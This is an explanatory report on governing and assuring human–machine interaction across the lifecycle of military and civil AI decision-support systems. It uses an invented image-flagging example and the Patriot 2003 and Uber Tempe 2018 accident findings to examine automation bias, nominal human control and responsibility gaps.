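# Governing and assuring human–machine interaction across the AI system lifecycle

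## What human–machine interaction, lifecycle and assurance mean

In governance debates, the term "human–machine interaction" now covers every point at which people shape, instruct, interpret, supervise or correct a machine, from planning to retirement. An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that works out from its input which prediction, recommendation or other output to produce. People interact with it in many roles. Officials decide what the system is for, developers choose its data and write its code, and testers try it out. Instructors teach others to use it, operators act on its outputs, and maintainers keep it running.

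Human–machine interaction involves more than the operator at the screen, although the term is sometimes used in that narrower sense. An operator can choose only among the options that other people have left open. *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of practices that the AutoPractices Project compiled with 49 specialists, warns that even senior commanders may believe they have more say than they do, because people earlier in the system's life have already made many of the decisions. Rule-makers increasingly treat the interaction as a subject of its own, since many failures arise from how people and machines work together rather than from either alone. Their texts share the terms lifecycle, oversight, control and assurance, which engineers, lawyers and soldiers do not always use in the same sense.

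### An image-flagging tool and its analyst

In a hypothetical example, a defence ministry's drones and satellites deliver more images than its staff can examine. A contractor's developers therefore train a model on images in which human labellers have outlined military vehicles. In service, the tool draws a box around any object that resembles a military vehicle and gives it a score between 0 and 1. An analyst examines each flagged object and confirms or rejects the flag. Only confirmed flags enter the intelligence picture on which a commander relies. The commander may then send a drone for a closer look, reroute a convoy or, after further checks, order a strike. Wrongly confirming a flag can therefore contribute to civilian deaths, while wrongly rejecting one can leave troops exposed to a vehicle that the tool had found.

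The chain resembles the example command system in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* (Assaad and Hepworth, 2025), where people and machines cross-confirm a possible threat before the commander considers it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a civil counterpart, in which a tool highlights suspect regions in head scans and scores the probability of a haemorrhage, while radiologists or emergency clinicians review the flags and decide on treatment.

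Both tools are decision-support systems, meaning that they offer information or recommendations and a person makes the decision. That person can rely on the output too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, or to miss what the machine fails to report. The aim is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

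One measure of the analyst's work is the detection share, the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the supervising person catches. Suppose the tool raises 1,000 flags in a week, 100 of them mark something harmless, and the analyst rejects 80 of those 100. Her detection share for false flags is 80 per cent. If the tool also missed 50 real vehicles and she looked only at flagged images, she caught none of those omissions, and her detection share for all wrong outputs is 80 out of 150, or 53 per cent. Anyone who quotes a detection share should therefore state which errors they counted. They should also report how many correct flags the analyst rejected, because rejecting every flag would catch all the false ones but make the tool useless.

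### Who acts at each stage

The AI system lifecycle is the sequence of stages from planning through design, development and deployment to operation and retirement. *A Framework for Human Decision-Making Through the Lifecycle*, a 2024 white paper on defence systems by a research group of IEEE, the international engineering association, divides it into nine stages. Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, and Hepworth, an Australian Army officer, reduce these to four. The AutoPractices Project keeps all nine and names the people who mainly act at each. The four stages and their people are as follows for the image-flagging tool.

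| Stage | Work at this stage | People | Their contribution to the image-flagging tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Define scope, objectives and limits of use | Political and strategic decision-makers, military planners, legal advisers | Decide which objects the tool may flag and in which region, and that nobody may act on an unconfirmed flag |
| Design | Set requirements, functions and interfaces | Designers, with future users | Decide whether the analyst sees the score, the surrounding image and a way to record doubt |
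| Develop | Build the system and test it | Developers, testers, instructors | Record where the training images came from; measure how analysts perform with the tool; train them to challenge it |
| Deploy | Bring the system into operation and maintain it | Commanders, operators, maintainers | Keep to the planned region and workload; compare flags with other sources; log errors; retest after updates |

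Assaad and Hepworth's model repeats three activities at every stage: evaluating legal, regulatory and policy requirements; considering the human, including training, education and the fit between people and system; and assessing risks. Under the model, organisations must assign each activity to one or more named people and document the assignment. Accordingly, they define responsible AI as AI whose developers' and users' actions are traceable and accountable across the lifecycle. Assaad and Hepworth exclude ethics as too broad for a technical model, a restriction that matters to anyone reusing their model.

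The contributions depend on one another. If the developers record that every training image came from one desert region, the record protects people only if a commander who is about to use the tool over farmland reads it and understands what it implies. The AutoPractices Project therefore asks organisations to produce such documentation and ensure that people read and understand it. The developers, in turn, need to know when an analyst keeps rejecting the tool's flags on greenhouses.

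The four-stage model is easy to remember, but it leaves out some of the people involved. It has no separate stage for retirement or for procurement, although many armed forces buy software off the shelf and never take part in its design. The agenda for the *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) convened in Geneva in June 2026, has a longer list: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. Because sale and procurement come after use, the list works better as an inventory of decision points than as a timetable. An organisation that adopts the four-stage model can add the purchasing official and the person who withdraws the system from service to its own version.

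### Two readings of the lifecycle

People disagree about what a lifecycle is, and this matters more than how many stages it has. Dorsey, Assaad and two colleagues, whose fields span law, engineering, political theory and international relations, took up the question in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* in the week before the Geneva meeting. They observe that engineers mean a broadly linear progression that brings a system into operation, with repeated cycles of work inside the phases. Lawyers, ethicists and social scientists often mean the continuing interaction of technologies, organisations, norms, professional habits and political incentives. The paper calls this second meaning socio-technical, because it concerns how people, organisations and technology affect one another. Assaad also co-wrote the four-stage model, so the same person can use both meanings.

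The engineering and socio-technical readings differ most over responsibility. In the engineering reading, an organisation assigns responsibility for each activity to identified people, whereas in the socio-technical reading, responsibility emerges from ongoing relationships among engineers, commanders, operators, procurement officials, legal advisers, policymakers and the populations the system affects.

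The engineering reading shows a reviewer where a test belongs, who should have done it and which document is missing. For example, a reviewer of the image-flagging tool can ask for the planning-stage statement of permitted uses and, if none exists, know whom to contact about it.

Other failures have no single source. Suppose the developers lower the tool's threshold in an update so that it misses fewer vehicles, and the number of flags doubles. The commander, who wants faster reports, praises quick turnaround. The analysts then spend half as long on each image, and their detection share drops. Everyone has followed the rules of their own stage, so finding the cause requires examining the relations among developer, commander and analyst. The socio-technical reading also includes the question of whether the organisation should use such a system at all, which comes before any requirement.

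Each reading has a weakness that the other helps correct. Dorsey and colleagues warn that a list of stages without specified oversight mechanisms can become a checklist that looks like responsible governance but constrains very little. In their own account, responsibility arises among many groups at once, which may make it hard for an investigator to hold anyone to it. As remedies, they propose documentation from the planning phase onwards, incident reporting, reassessment after significant changes and feedback from use into design. They acknowledge that engineers in aviation and other safety-critical fields already rely on such measures. In practice, it is better to use the stages to decide who owes which evidence and when, and the socio-technical reading to decide what that evidence should cover.

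### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about the operator's role often begin with the "loop", the cycle of detecting something, deciding what to do about it and acting. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes three labels in common use for weapon systems:

- In the loop, a person must authorise the release of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list.
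- On the loop, the system can detect targets and fire on them by itself, while a person supervises and may have only a time-restricted veto.
- Out of the loop (or off it), the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without human involvement or oversight.

The labels show who holds formal authority, but not whether that person can use it in time. A veto works only if the person can notice a problem, understand it, decide and act before the system's action becomes irreversible. The time available depends on workload, information and the speed of events. The analyst is in the loop because no flag proceeds without her confirmation, but if she receives 400 flags an hour, she has nine seconds for each. A supervisor on the loop of a function that automatically steers a surveillance camera has a weaker formal role. But if he has two minutes to cancel each movement and a second sensor to consult,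 he has a better chance of stopping an error than she does.

The labels are even less informative for decision-support systems. A person always has the final say over the output, so every such system counts as "in the loop", however carelessly it is run. Bode (2026), speaking at the Geneva exchanges, used the term "nominal human control" for cases where people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so.

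The AutoPractices Project's definition of human agency sets a more demanding test. A person exercises agency over a system if they can understand and reasonably foresee its functions and effects in the relevant context, deliberate and decide on suitable action in time, and act in a way that affects how the system is used. The hurried analyst meets the third condition, since her rejection stops a flag, but she probably fails the second. Whether she can foresee the tool's errors depends on her training and on what the developers documented about their data.

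Loop labels also direct attention to the final decision, although much useful intervention happens elsewhere. Human oversight means monitoring a system's operation and intervening when needed to reduce risk, and Gaube and colleagues divide it into at least three layers. Real-time oversight covers single outputs, as when the analyst rejects a flag. Systemic oversight covers patterns across many outputs, as when a developer notices that accuracy has declined since the autumn and retrains the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, an official can require the contractor to correct a known fault. An analyst with nine seconds per flag may need the other two layers more than another warning on her screen.

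Diplomats in the UN talks on autonomous weapons use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which avoids the language of humans being "in the loop". It means the human role that the circumstances of use require. That role can differ between a quiet border and a battle, so someone still has to state what a given context requires.

### Verification, validation, evaluation and assurance

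Anyone who makes such a demand must also be able to show that the people and the machine meet it. Engineers call the technical checks TEVV, short for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Assaad and Hepworth's definitions of these terms also apply to the image-flagging tool.

Verification means checking whether a system meets a written requirement, regulation or specification, and developers often do it internally. If the contract requires the tool to display a flag within two seconds of receiving an image, an engineer can time it and answer yes or no. In computer science, formal verification commonly uses mathematical proof to establish that a system satisfies a requirement.

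Validation checks whether the system meets the needs of its customer and other stakeholders. Analysts from the unit that will use the tool might try it on a day's real imagery and report whether it helps them find vehicles. A tool can pass verification but fail validation. If the specification's writers considered only daylight images, the tool may meet every requirement and still be of little use to a unit that works mostly at dusk.

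Evaluation assesses how well a system performs and how reliable and safe it is. For example, testers could measure the tool's false flags and the share of cases the analysts detect at 50, 100 and 400 flags an hour. Evaluation overlaps with verification because evaluators also compare results with requirements, but a good evaluation also reports the level of performance measured under stated conditions, which a pass or fail result omits.

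Assurance builds on these activities by presenting their results to other people. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. The aim is justified trust, meaning confidence based on evidence that someone else can inspect. For the image-flagging tool, an independent reviewer might tell the approving commander that trained analysts catch at least 90 per cent of false flags in daylight, over terrain like that in the training images, at no more than 60 flags an hour. The reviewer would attach the test results and list the untested conditions. Practitioners call such a claim an assurance case when it is set out as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting.

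The reviewer's claim is about the analysts and the tool together, under a particular workload. If the commander later doubles the number of flags per analyst, the evidence no longer supports the claim, even though the software is unchanged. The UK definition refers to the trustworthiness of AI systems, which readers could misread as meaning the software alone.

Legal review is a separate examination of whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare that a state acquires would be lawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states party to it to conduct this review. The AutoPractices Project suggests that testers and lawyers may combine parts of their work, but cautions that technical performance is not the same as legal compliance. The image-flagging tool could meet every numerical target and still leave the analyst without the context she needs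 to tell a military truck from a civilian one.

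## Why governance treats the interaction as a separate issue

The image-flagging software can pass its tests and be lawful for its intended use, while the analyst and the tool together still let too many errors through. Researchers and officials give four arguments for examining the interaction in its own right. First, some failures occur only when a person and a machine work together. Second, early choices determine what an operator can later see and do. Third, many rules rely on human oversight as their safeguard, so they fail when it fails. Fourth, when many people share responsibility for a system, investigators struggle to trace who was responsible for what. All four arguments have merit, but each goes somewhat further than the evidence supports.

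### Failures that exist only in the combination

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how two sound parts can make a poor whole. The number of wrong flags that the analyst accepts is

wrong flags accepted = N × e × (1 − d)

where N is the number of flags, e is the share of them that are wrong, and d is the analyst's detection share for those wrong flags. With N = 1,000, e = 0.10 and d = 0.80, the tool raises 100 wrong flags, the analyst catches 80, and 20 pass.

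The contractor then delivers a model that halves the error rate to e = 0.05. If the analyst stayed as watchful as before, only 10 wrong flags would pass. But she sees so few mistakes that she starts to trust the tool, and her detection share falls to 0.30. She catches 15 of the 50 wrong flags and accepts 35, so the intelligence picture contains 75 per cent more errors than it did with the old model.

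| Situation (invented numbers, N = 1,000) | e | d | Wrong flags raised | Wrong flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 0.10 | 0.80 | 100 | 20 |
| Better tool, same detection share | 0.05 | 0.80 | 50 | 10 |
| Better tool, mostly easy errors removed | 0.05 | 0.60 | 50 | 20 |
| Better tool, less watchful analyst | 0.05 | 0.30 | 50 | 35 |

A test of the software alone and an earlier test of the analyst would both accurately show their results: the error rate had halved, and she caught 80 per cent of wrong flags. Anyone who combined the two results would predict 10 accepted errors. To find the 35, testers would have to observe analysts who had used the new version long enough to change their habits.

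By this formula, a better tool reduces accepted errors only if the share of errors the analyst misses grows by a smaller factor than the tool's error rate shrinks. Here the tool's error rate has halved, so the benefit disappears once the analyst's miss rate doubles, from 20 to 40 per cent.

Her detection share can fall even if she is as careful as before. Suppose that 80 of the original 100 wrong flags marked greenhouses, which she always recognised, and 20 marked civilian lorries, which she always mistook for army trucks. If the new model avoids 50 of the greenhouse errors, she catches 30 of the remaining 50 errors and still misses the 20 lorries. Her share falls from 80% to 60% because the contractor has removed only errors that she would have caught anyway. Telling her to concentrate would not help, but a wider view of the road might.

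Whether people become less watchful is an empirical question. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites research on pilots whose awareness generally declined as automation increased, but also notes that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall. The combined effect can therefore be good even where attention suffers. The formula allows for both outcomes, and only measurement can show which one applies in a given organisation.

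Elish's account of autopilot certification suggests why organisations may fail to measure human–machine interaction. US regulators certify an autopilot as software and consider it to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. She argues that the pilot, software and hardware work as one system in practice. When an accident is caused mainly by the interaction between pilot and automation, no certificate covers that cause, so the pilot appears to be the only part that malfunctioned.

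Dorsey and colleagues similarly trace many of the most significant risks of military AI to interactions among systems, people and institutions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and calls it a myth that the primary risks lie in the technology itself. The case for separate treatment does not need this stronger claim, which would fail if half of the tool's flags were wrong. The tool would then be the main problem, however well the analyst worked.

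### Bode's account of human agency

Bode's 2025 brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, gives this argument a theoretical basis. She describes human agency as the capacity to decide and act, which includes making choices for reasons, and says that a person's social and cultural setting shapes it. She prefers "agency" to "control" because "control" suggests that influence runs only from an individual to a machine, whereas "agency" also covers how the machine changes the way the person decides.

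She calls the result distributed agency. The idea comes from actor-network theory, a school of social research that counts anyone or anything taking part in a process as an "actant". On this view, agency arises in the relations between people and technologies, and studying either alone cannot explain it. The image-flagging tool lets the analyst search far more images than she could unaided, but its output also determines which objects she looks at, often without the context that would explain them. If the developers later retrain the model on her confirmed flags, the errors she accepted become part of its training data.

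Bode places practices on a spectrum from more human agency to more machine agency. Several pressures push practices towards the machine end. Automation bias grows under stress, more data arrives than people can read, and commanders who want to fight at machine speed come to see human deliberation as delay. She recommends that armed forces map their practices on the spectrum and then decide which positions they can accept. Greater machine agency may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets.

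The same practice can move between those two categories. With the image-flagging tool, sorting images is data processing, but it becomes part of target nomination once a commander considers striking a flagged vehicle, although nothing has changed on the analyst's screen. An organisation that assesses the tool only once, as an aid to sorting, would miss this change in use. Bode also points out that armed forces connect many people and systems, so one analyst's confirmed flag may become the input to another tool whose user never sees the original image.

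Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, object to the common question of what happens if a system misidentifies a target, because it presents the system as the decision-maker and hides the people who built, approved and deployed it. They would ask instead what happens when a person permits a deployment that then leads to force against civilians. Talk of machine agency has the same drawback, even though Bode's brief stresses that machines have no agency separate from the people who designed them and labelled their data. The governance argument does not need the term, because it requires only that a tool's output affects how its user decides, as it does in the calculation.

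### Early choices limit the operator

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper for NATO by Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describes six dimensions of human control that a NATO team had developed. Each is a matter of degree and can change during operation. Applied to the image-flagging tool, the dimensions show how much other people decide before the analyst's first shift.

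| Dimension of control | What it depends on for the analyst | Who settles it first |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Whether she can mark a flag as uncertain or pass it to a colleague | Designers |
| Ability to affect the system | Whether she can change the score threshold or exclude an area | Designers |
| Time | How many flags per hour the staffing plan assumes | Planners |
| Understanding of the situation | Whether she sees the surrounding terrain and reports from other sources | Designers and planners |
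| Understanding of the system | Whether she knows what a score of 0.7 means and where the training images came from | Developers and instructors |
| Ability to predict behaviour | Whether she has practised with images taken at dusk or in snow | Instructors |

Boardman and McNeish judge that the design and development stage potentially has the greatest effect on human involvement, because that is when teams define the requirements and divide functions between people and machine. Dorsey and colleagues look earlier, to the planning phase. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025) discuss twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across the whole lifecycle, and conclude from them that organisations must build in human agency from before development through to review after use.

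Conn and Bode add a reason specific to autonomy. A system is most autonomous when in use, so humans have more scope to control it earlier in the lifecycle. This is right about control over the system's general behaviour, but knowledge of the particular case increases closer to use. The developer who selects the training images influences every flag the tool raises, but cannot know that refugees will be driving old army trucks along a certain road next spring, whereas the analyst may know. Early control therefore cannot replace judgement in use, and its main value is to leave the analyst able to apply what she knows.

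Early choices do not determine everything. Boardman and McNeish describe how commanders can restrict when and where a system operates and what it may do, or set conditions for aborting its use. In the example, a commander who finds 400 flags an hour too many can assign more analysts or send up fewer drones, but cannot show the analyst an infrared image if the contractor never built a display for it. Reviewers have limited time during planning and design, so it makes sense for them to spend it on choices like the display, which later staff could reverse only through a new contract.

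### Rules that depend on a person noticing

States refer to the human role in many commitments on military AI. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds such references in the principles of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the call to action from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), and a US political declaration. The US defence department's directive, quoted in *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

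Such rules permit a fallible machine on the understanding that a person will supervise it. In the invented example, an official might accept a tool with 10 per cent wrong flags because the analyst catches most of them, leaving uncaught errors in only 2 per cent of all flags. If her detection share is really 0.30, uncaught errors remain in 7 per cent. If it is zero, all the errors pass, yet the organisation still satisfies a rule that requires only human confirmation. The organisation may then be worse off than with no analyst, because a commander who believes that someone has checked the flags has less reason to check them again and may use the tool more widely.

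Bode's brief quotes the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who observe that the regulatory idea of a human in the loop typically does not "account for the humans' needs, skills, or frailties". A person added on these terms may serve no practical purpose. Boardman and McNeish likewise warn that organisations may include people mainly to satisfy policy.

Diplomats have begun to respond. At the Geneva exchanges in June 2026, Bode pointed to specific measures in the UN expert group's draft text on autonomous weapons for implementing human judgement and control. She reads them as an attempt to prevent that control from becoming nominal, though she acknowledges that the draft does not state this purpose. She also sees a requirement emerging in the debate that could make sufficient capacity to exercise human agency a condition for complying with international humanitarian law, which governs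 conduct in war. If states accepted it, a reviewer would have to ask whether the analyst was able to judge the flags, because her presence at the screen would no longer be enough.

The argument applies to rules that prescribe a human role. It has less force against rules that prohibit a result, such as the ban on attacking civilians, which binds the commander whether or not the analyst noticed anything. Where other safeguards exist, the analyst's failure also weakens the protection without removing it. In the example, the commander must order further checks before a strike. These checks add the most protection if they can fail for different reasons from the first one. A second officer who sees the same cropped image, now with the word "confirmed" beside it, may well repeat the analyst's mistake.

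### Responsibility that is hard to trace

Conn and Bode use "responsibility" in a legal sense, for establishing whether a state has committed an internationally wrongful act or a person has committed a war crime. "Accountability" means making officials or institutions answer for their actions and providing recourse when they fail to meet their obligations. A wrong flag can make it difficult to establish responsibility and ensure accountability.

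Suppose one of the 35 accepted errors contributes to a strike on a civilian lorry. The developers had halved the error rate, as their contract required. The planners had set the workload using the analyst's old detection share, the latest figure available. The commander relied on a confirmed flag and a further check that repeated the error. The system's log shows that the analyst pressed "confirm". Her decision is the easiest to find, although she may have had the least influence over the outcome.

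Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish examined reports and news coverage of a nuclear accident and an airliner crash, and found that they focused on the operators even where designers, managers and regulators had shaped what the operators could know and do. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. This has not changed for decades, while software has taken over much of the flying.

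Elish's evidence concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and does not establish how a military court would treat an analyst. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose software faults gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame fell on the computer and its manufacturer. The operators could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. Misplaced blame is therefore more likely when an accident attracts immediate publicity and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it, as an analyst with a "reject" button would.

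*Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, argues that the worry about lost responsibility has limits. The military command structure remains in place when a force adopts AI. A state still answers for its forces' conduct, even if an autonomous system influenced or carried out a particular decision. Operators remain subject to criminal law, and prosecutors must still prove their state of mind. The report describes responsibility as distributed, joint or shared, as it is for any complex military system.

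A victim's government would therefore know which state to address, but it would be harder to establish who within that state knew about a weakness and could have acted on it. If the planners did not know that the detection share had fallen, and the analyst accepted the flag in good faith, perhaps no individual committed a crime. Legal scholars call such cases "responsibility gaps", and Bode thinks that distributed agency makes them more pressing.

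Conn and Bode suggest it would help an investigator to ask whether the operator had enough training on the interface, whether the data arrived in a form and at a speed she could follow, and whether she understood the system's limits. If the answers are no, it may be unreasonable to hold her or even her commander accountable, and responsibility may lie with people at earlier stages. All three questions concern the interaction, and an investigator can answer them only if someone recorded the training, the workload and the known limits before anything went wrong.

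### Objections to special treatment

Human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment, has dealt with inattentive operators and confusing displays for decades. Boardman and McNeish rely on its established methods, such as breaking a job into tasks to decide which ones a machine should perform. Conn and Bode recommend the standard for Human Readiness Levels, which the US defence department has adopted. It rates from 1 to 9 how ready evaluation has shown a technology to be for human use, and it parallels the scale NASA devised for technical maturity. They cite initial research suggesting that such scales improve attention to users, but this is too little evidence to call the framework "proven", as they later do.

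Bode answers that military planners often use a crude version of the discipline, dividing work by listing what people do better and what machines do better. This treats strengths as fixed, but giving a task to a machine changes what the remaining human task demands. A person who once searched images must now stay alert for rare errors in the machine's search, which people do badly. But Bode draws this criticism from researchers in the field itself, so it is weak evidence that the field lacks an answer. The engineer is largely right about methods, but engineering cannot oblige anyone to use them. The autopilot certificates Elish describes covered only the software despite decades of human-factors research, and Conn and Bode report that common standards for testing AI in defence do not yet exist. Governance has to establish who must test the person and machine together and who may refuse approval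 if the results are poor.

Lawyers similarly object that existing law already covers the matter. The rules on distinguishing civilians from combatants and on taking precautions apply whatever tool an armed force uses. GC REAIM adds that states have a duty of due diligence, which changes as risks change and obliges them to test their systems thoroughly. Conn and Bode respond that states negotiated these laws with conventional weapons in mind. The negotiators assumed that commanders understood how a weapon worked and could predict its effects, and focused on the moment of use. Conn and Bode conclude that new or updated rules may be needed to reach decision-makers at earlier stages.

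Both sides can be right, because a general duty may apply without specifying how to fulfil it. The law obliges a commander to take feasible precautions, for example, but does not specify how many flags an analyst can judge in an hour. In its reading of due diligence, GC REAIM expects states to adopt best practices and technical guidelines as they emerge. Standards for the interaction could therefore specify what existing duties require, and states would need new treaty rules only where no existing duty covers the person concerned.

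The objection that requiring human involvement can do harm deserves more weight than it often gets. Boardman and McNeish list conditions in which real-time human supervision is infeasible or undesirable. An enemy may jam communications, a defensive system may have to respond faster than a person can, or there may be more systems or information than people can supervise. They do not measure how much requiring supervision would reduce performance in these conditions.

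In the invented example, 950 of the better tool's 1,000 flags are correct. If the less watchful analyst mistakenly rejects 4 per cent of these, her review discards 38 real vehicles along with 15 false ones. That may do more harm than good when a flag only points a second camera at an object, but the force may have good reason to accept the loss when a flag can contribute to a strike. A blanket requirement for human confirmation would treat the two uses alike.

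Where live supervision cannot work, Boardman and McNeish propose exercising control in advance, for example by limiting the area and duration of use. Planners must then foresee the legal and ethical problems that an operator would otherwise have handled as they arose. Elish's work on blame gives a reason to match the operator's accountability to the time, information and authority she actually has. An organisation that cannot give the analyst enough of these should not present her confirmation as its safeguard.

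Finally, lifecycle governance may add more paperwork than protection. Dorsey and colleagues recommend documentation as a remedy for checklists that staff complete mechanically, but staff can complete the documentation just as mechanically. Conn and Bode propose a more demanding use for these records, in which testers flag the problem during testing if the results suggest that a system turns its users into button pushers. For the image-flagging tool, a useful entry would go beyond "analysts trained" and give the analysts' detection share since the last update, the lowest acceptable share, and the name of the officer who must suspend the tool if the analysts fall below it.

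## What accidents and experiments show about people supervising machines

Investigators have reconstructed two accidents in which trained people were supervising an automated system that misclassified what it had detected. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The official findings cover both the people at the controls and earlier choices by others about software, training, staffing and rules. Research on monitoring, and newer work on AI agents, helps show which lessons apply beyond missiles and cars.

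### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and launches interceptors at incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its inquiry into Patriot's performance in Iraq but kept the full report secret. The Patriot batteries were assigned to defend against ballistic missiles. They had no general air defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected. The board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

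Patriot batteries also fired on two coalition aircraft, which CNAS (2017), a US security think tank, identifies as a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Three crew members died. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time, with a pilot and a navigator on board.

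The Defense Science Board's figures show how an error that is rare per sortie can make up a large share of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and there were two wrongful engagements, which a tester might report as an error rate of 0.005 per cent. But crews engaged only nine real missiles, so 2 of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The per-sortie rate is rough, because many sorties may never have passed near a battery. Even so, the comparison gives a crew good reason to question an alarm that nothing else confirms.

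The board identified three shortfalls, but cautioned that investigators often had too little data to establish exact causes. First, identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends an aircraft a coded query and expects a coded reply, performed very poorly. Training exercises had already exposed the weakness, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Second, air defence units lacked a shared picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's displays, software and operating rules were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The system ran largely automatically, and the army had trained operators to trust the software.

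A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado separately. Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was that the battery, following its rules for self-defence, had mistaken the aircraft for a hostile anti-radiation missile. Several other factors contributed, including a failure of the Tornado's own IFF equipment. FlightGlobal (2004), an aviation news outlet, reported that the inquiry suspected a power failure and that the aircrew had thought the equipment was working.

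The criteria in the Patriot computer covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, according to *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a pilots' forum thread that reproduces the inquiry's summary. The Tornado matched these criteria as it began its descent towards the base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the rules of engagement gave friendly aircraft too little protection.

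Neither inquiry sorted its findings by lifecycle stage, but most of them fit the four-stage model without difficulty.

| Official finding | Stage | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Self-defence rules gave friendly aircraft too little protection | Plan | Commanders and legal advisers |
| Classification criteria covered missiles from around the world | Design, with a second chance at deployment | Engineers, then staff who knew Iraq's weapons |
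| Displays and software suited heavy missile attacks | Design | Designers, with future users |
| Operators learned to trust the software and react quickly | Develop | Instructors |
| IFF performed badly in exercises and nobody fixed it | Develop and deploy | Testers, maintainers and budget holders |
| Weak communication links isolated some batteries | Plan and deploy | Planners and commanders |

Later writers have drawn firmer lessons. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) gives his personal view after more than 35 years of work on air and missile defence, much of it as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, quotes him as concluding that an automated system becomes fully automated in practice if its crew lacks adequate training. This fits the official finding about trust in the software, but it puts more weight on training than either inquiry did. Better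 training would not have repaired the IFF equipment. *Machine Failing* (2024) focuses on procurement instead. It argues that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only in final testing, too late to change the basic design. Its example is a Patriot battery that failed to intercept a Scud missile, so it supports the claim about the 2003 losses only by analogy.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to support this. Greater control would have done little to protect the Tornado if the operator had only a track that met the criteria, with no friendly reply and no report from another unit. The recommendation therefore depends on the board's other proposals, which include repairing IFF, improving the shared picture and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. Greater operator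 control may also conflict with the need for speed, since the board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require the automatic design.

### The Tempe collision of 2018

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour while a woman was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. One operator sat behind the wheel, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

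| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches among "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
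| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The system had detected the pedestrian early enough but never predicted her path correctly. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it often treated her as stationary. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

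The designers had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could have made the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard or the operator could take control. If the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system would only slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. The design relied on the operator as the main safeguard in such an emergency, but the system's only alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision.

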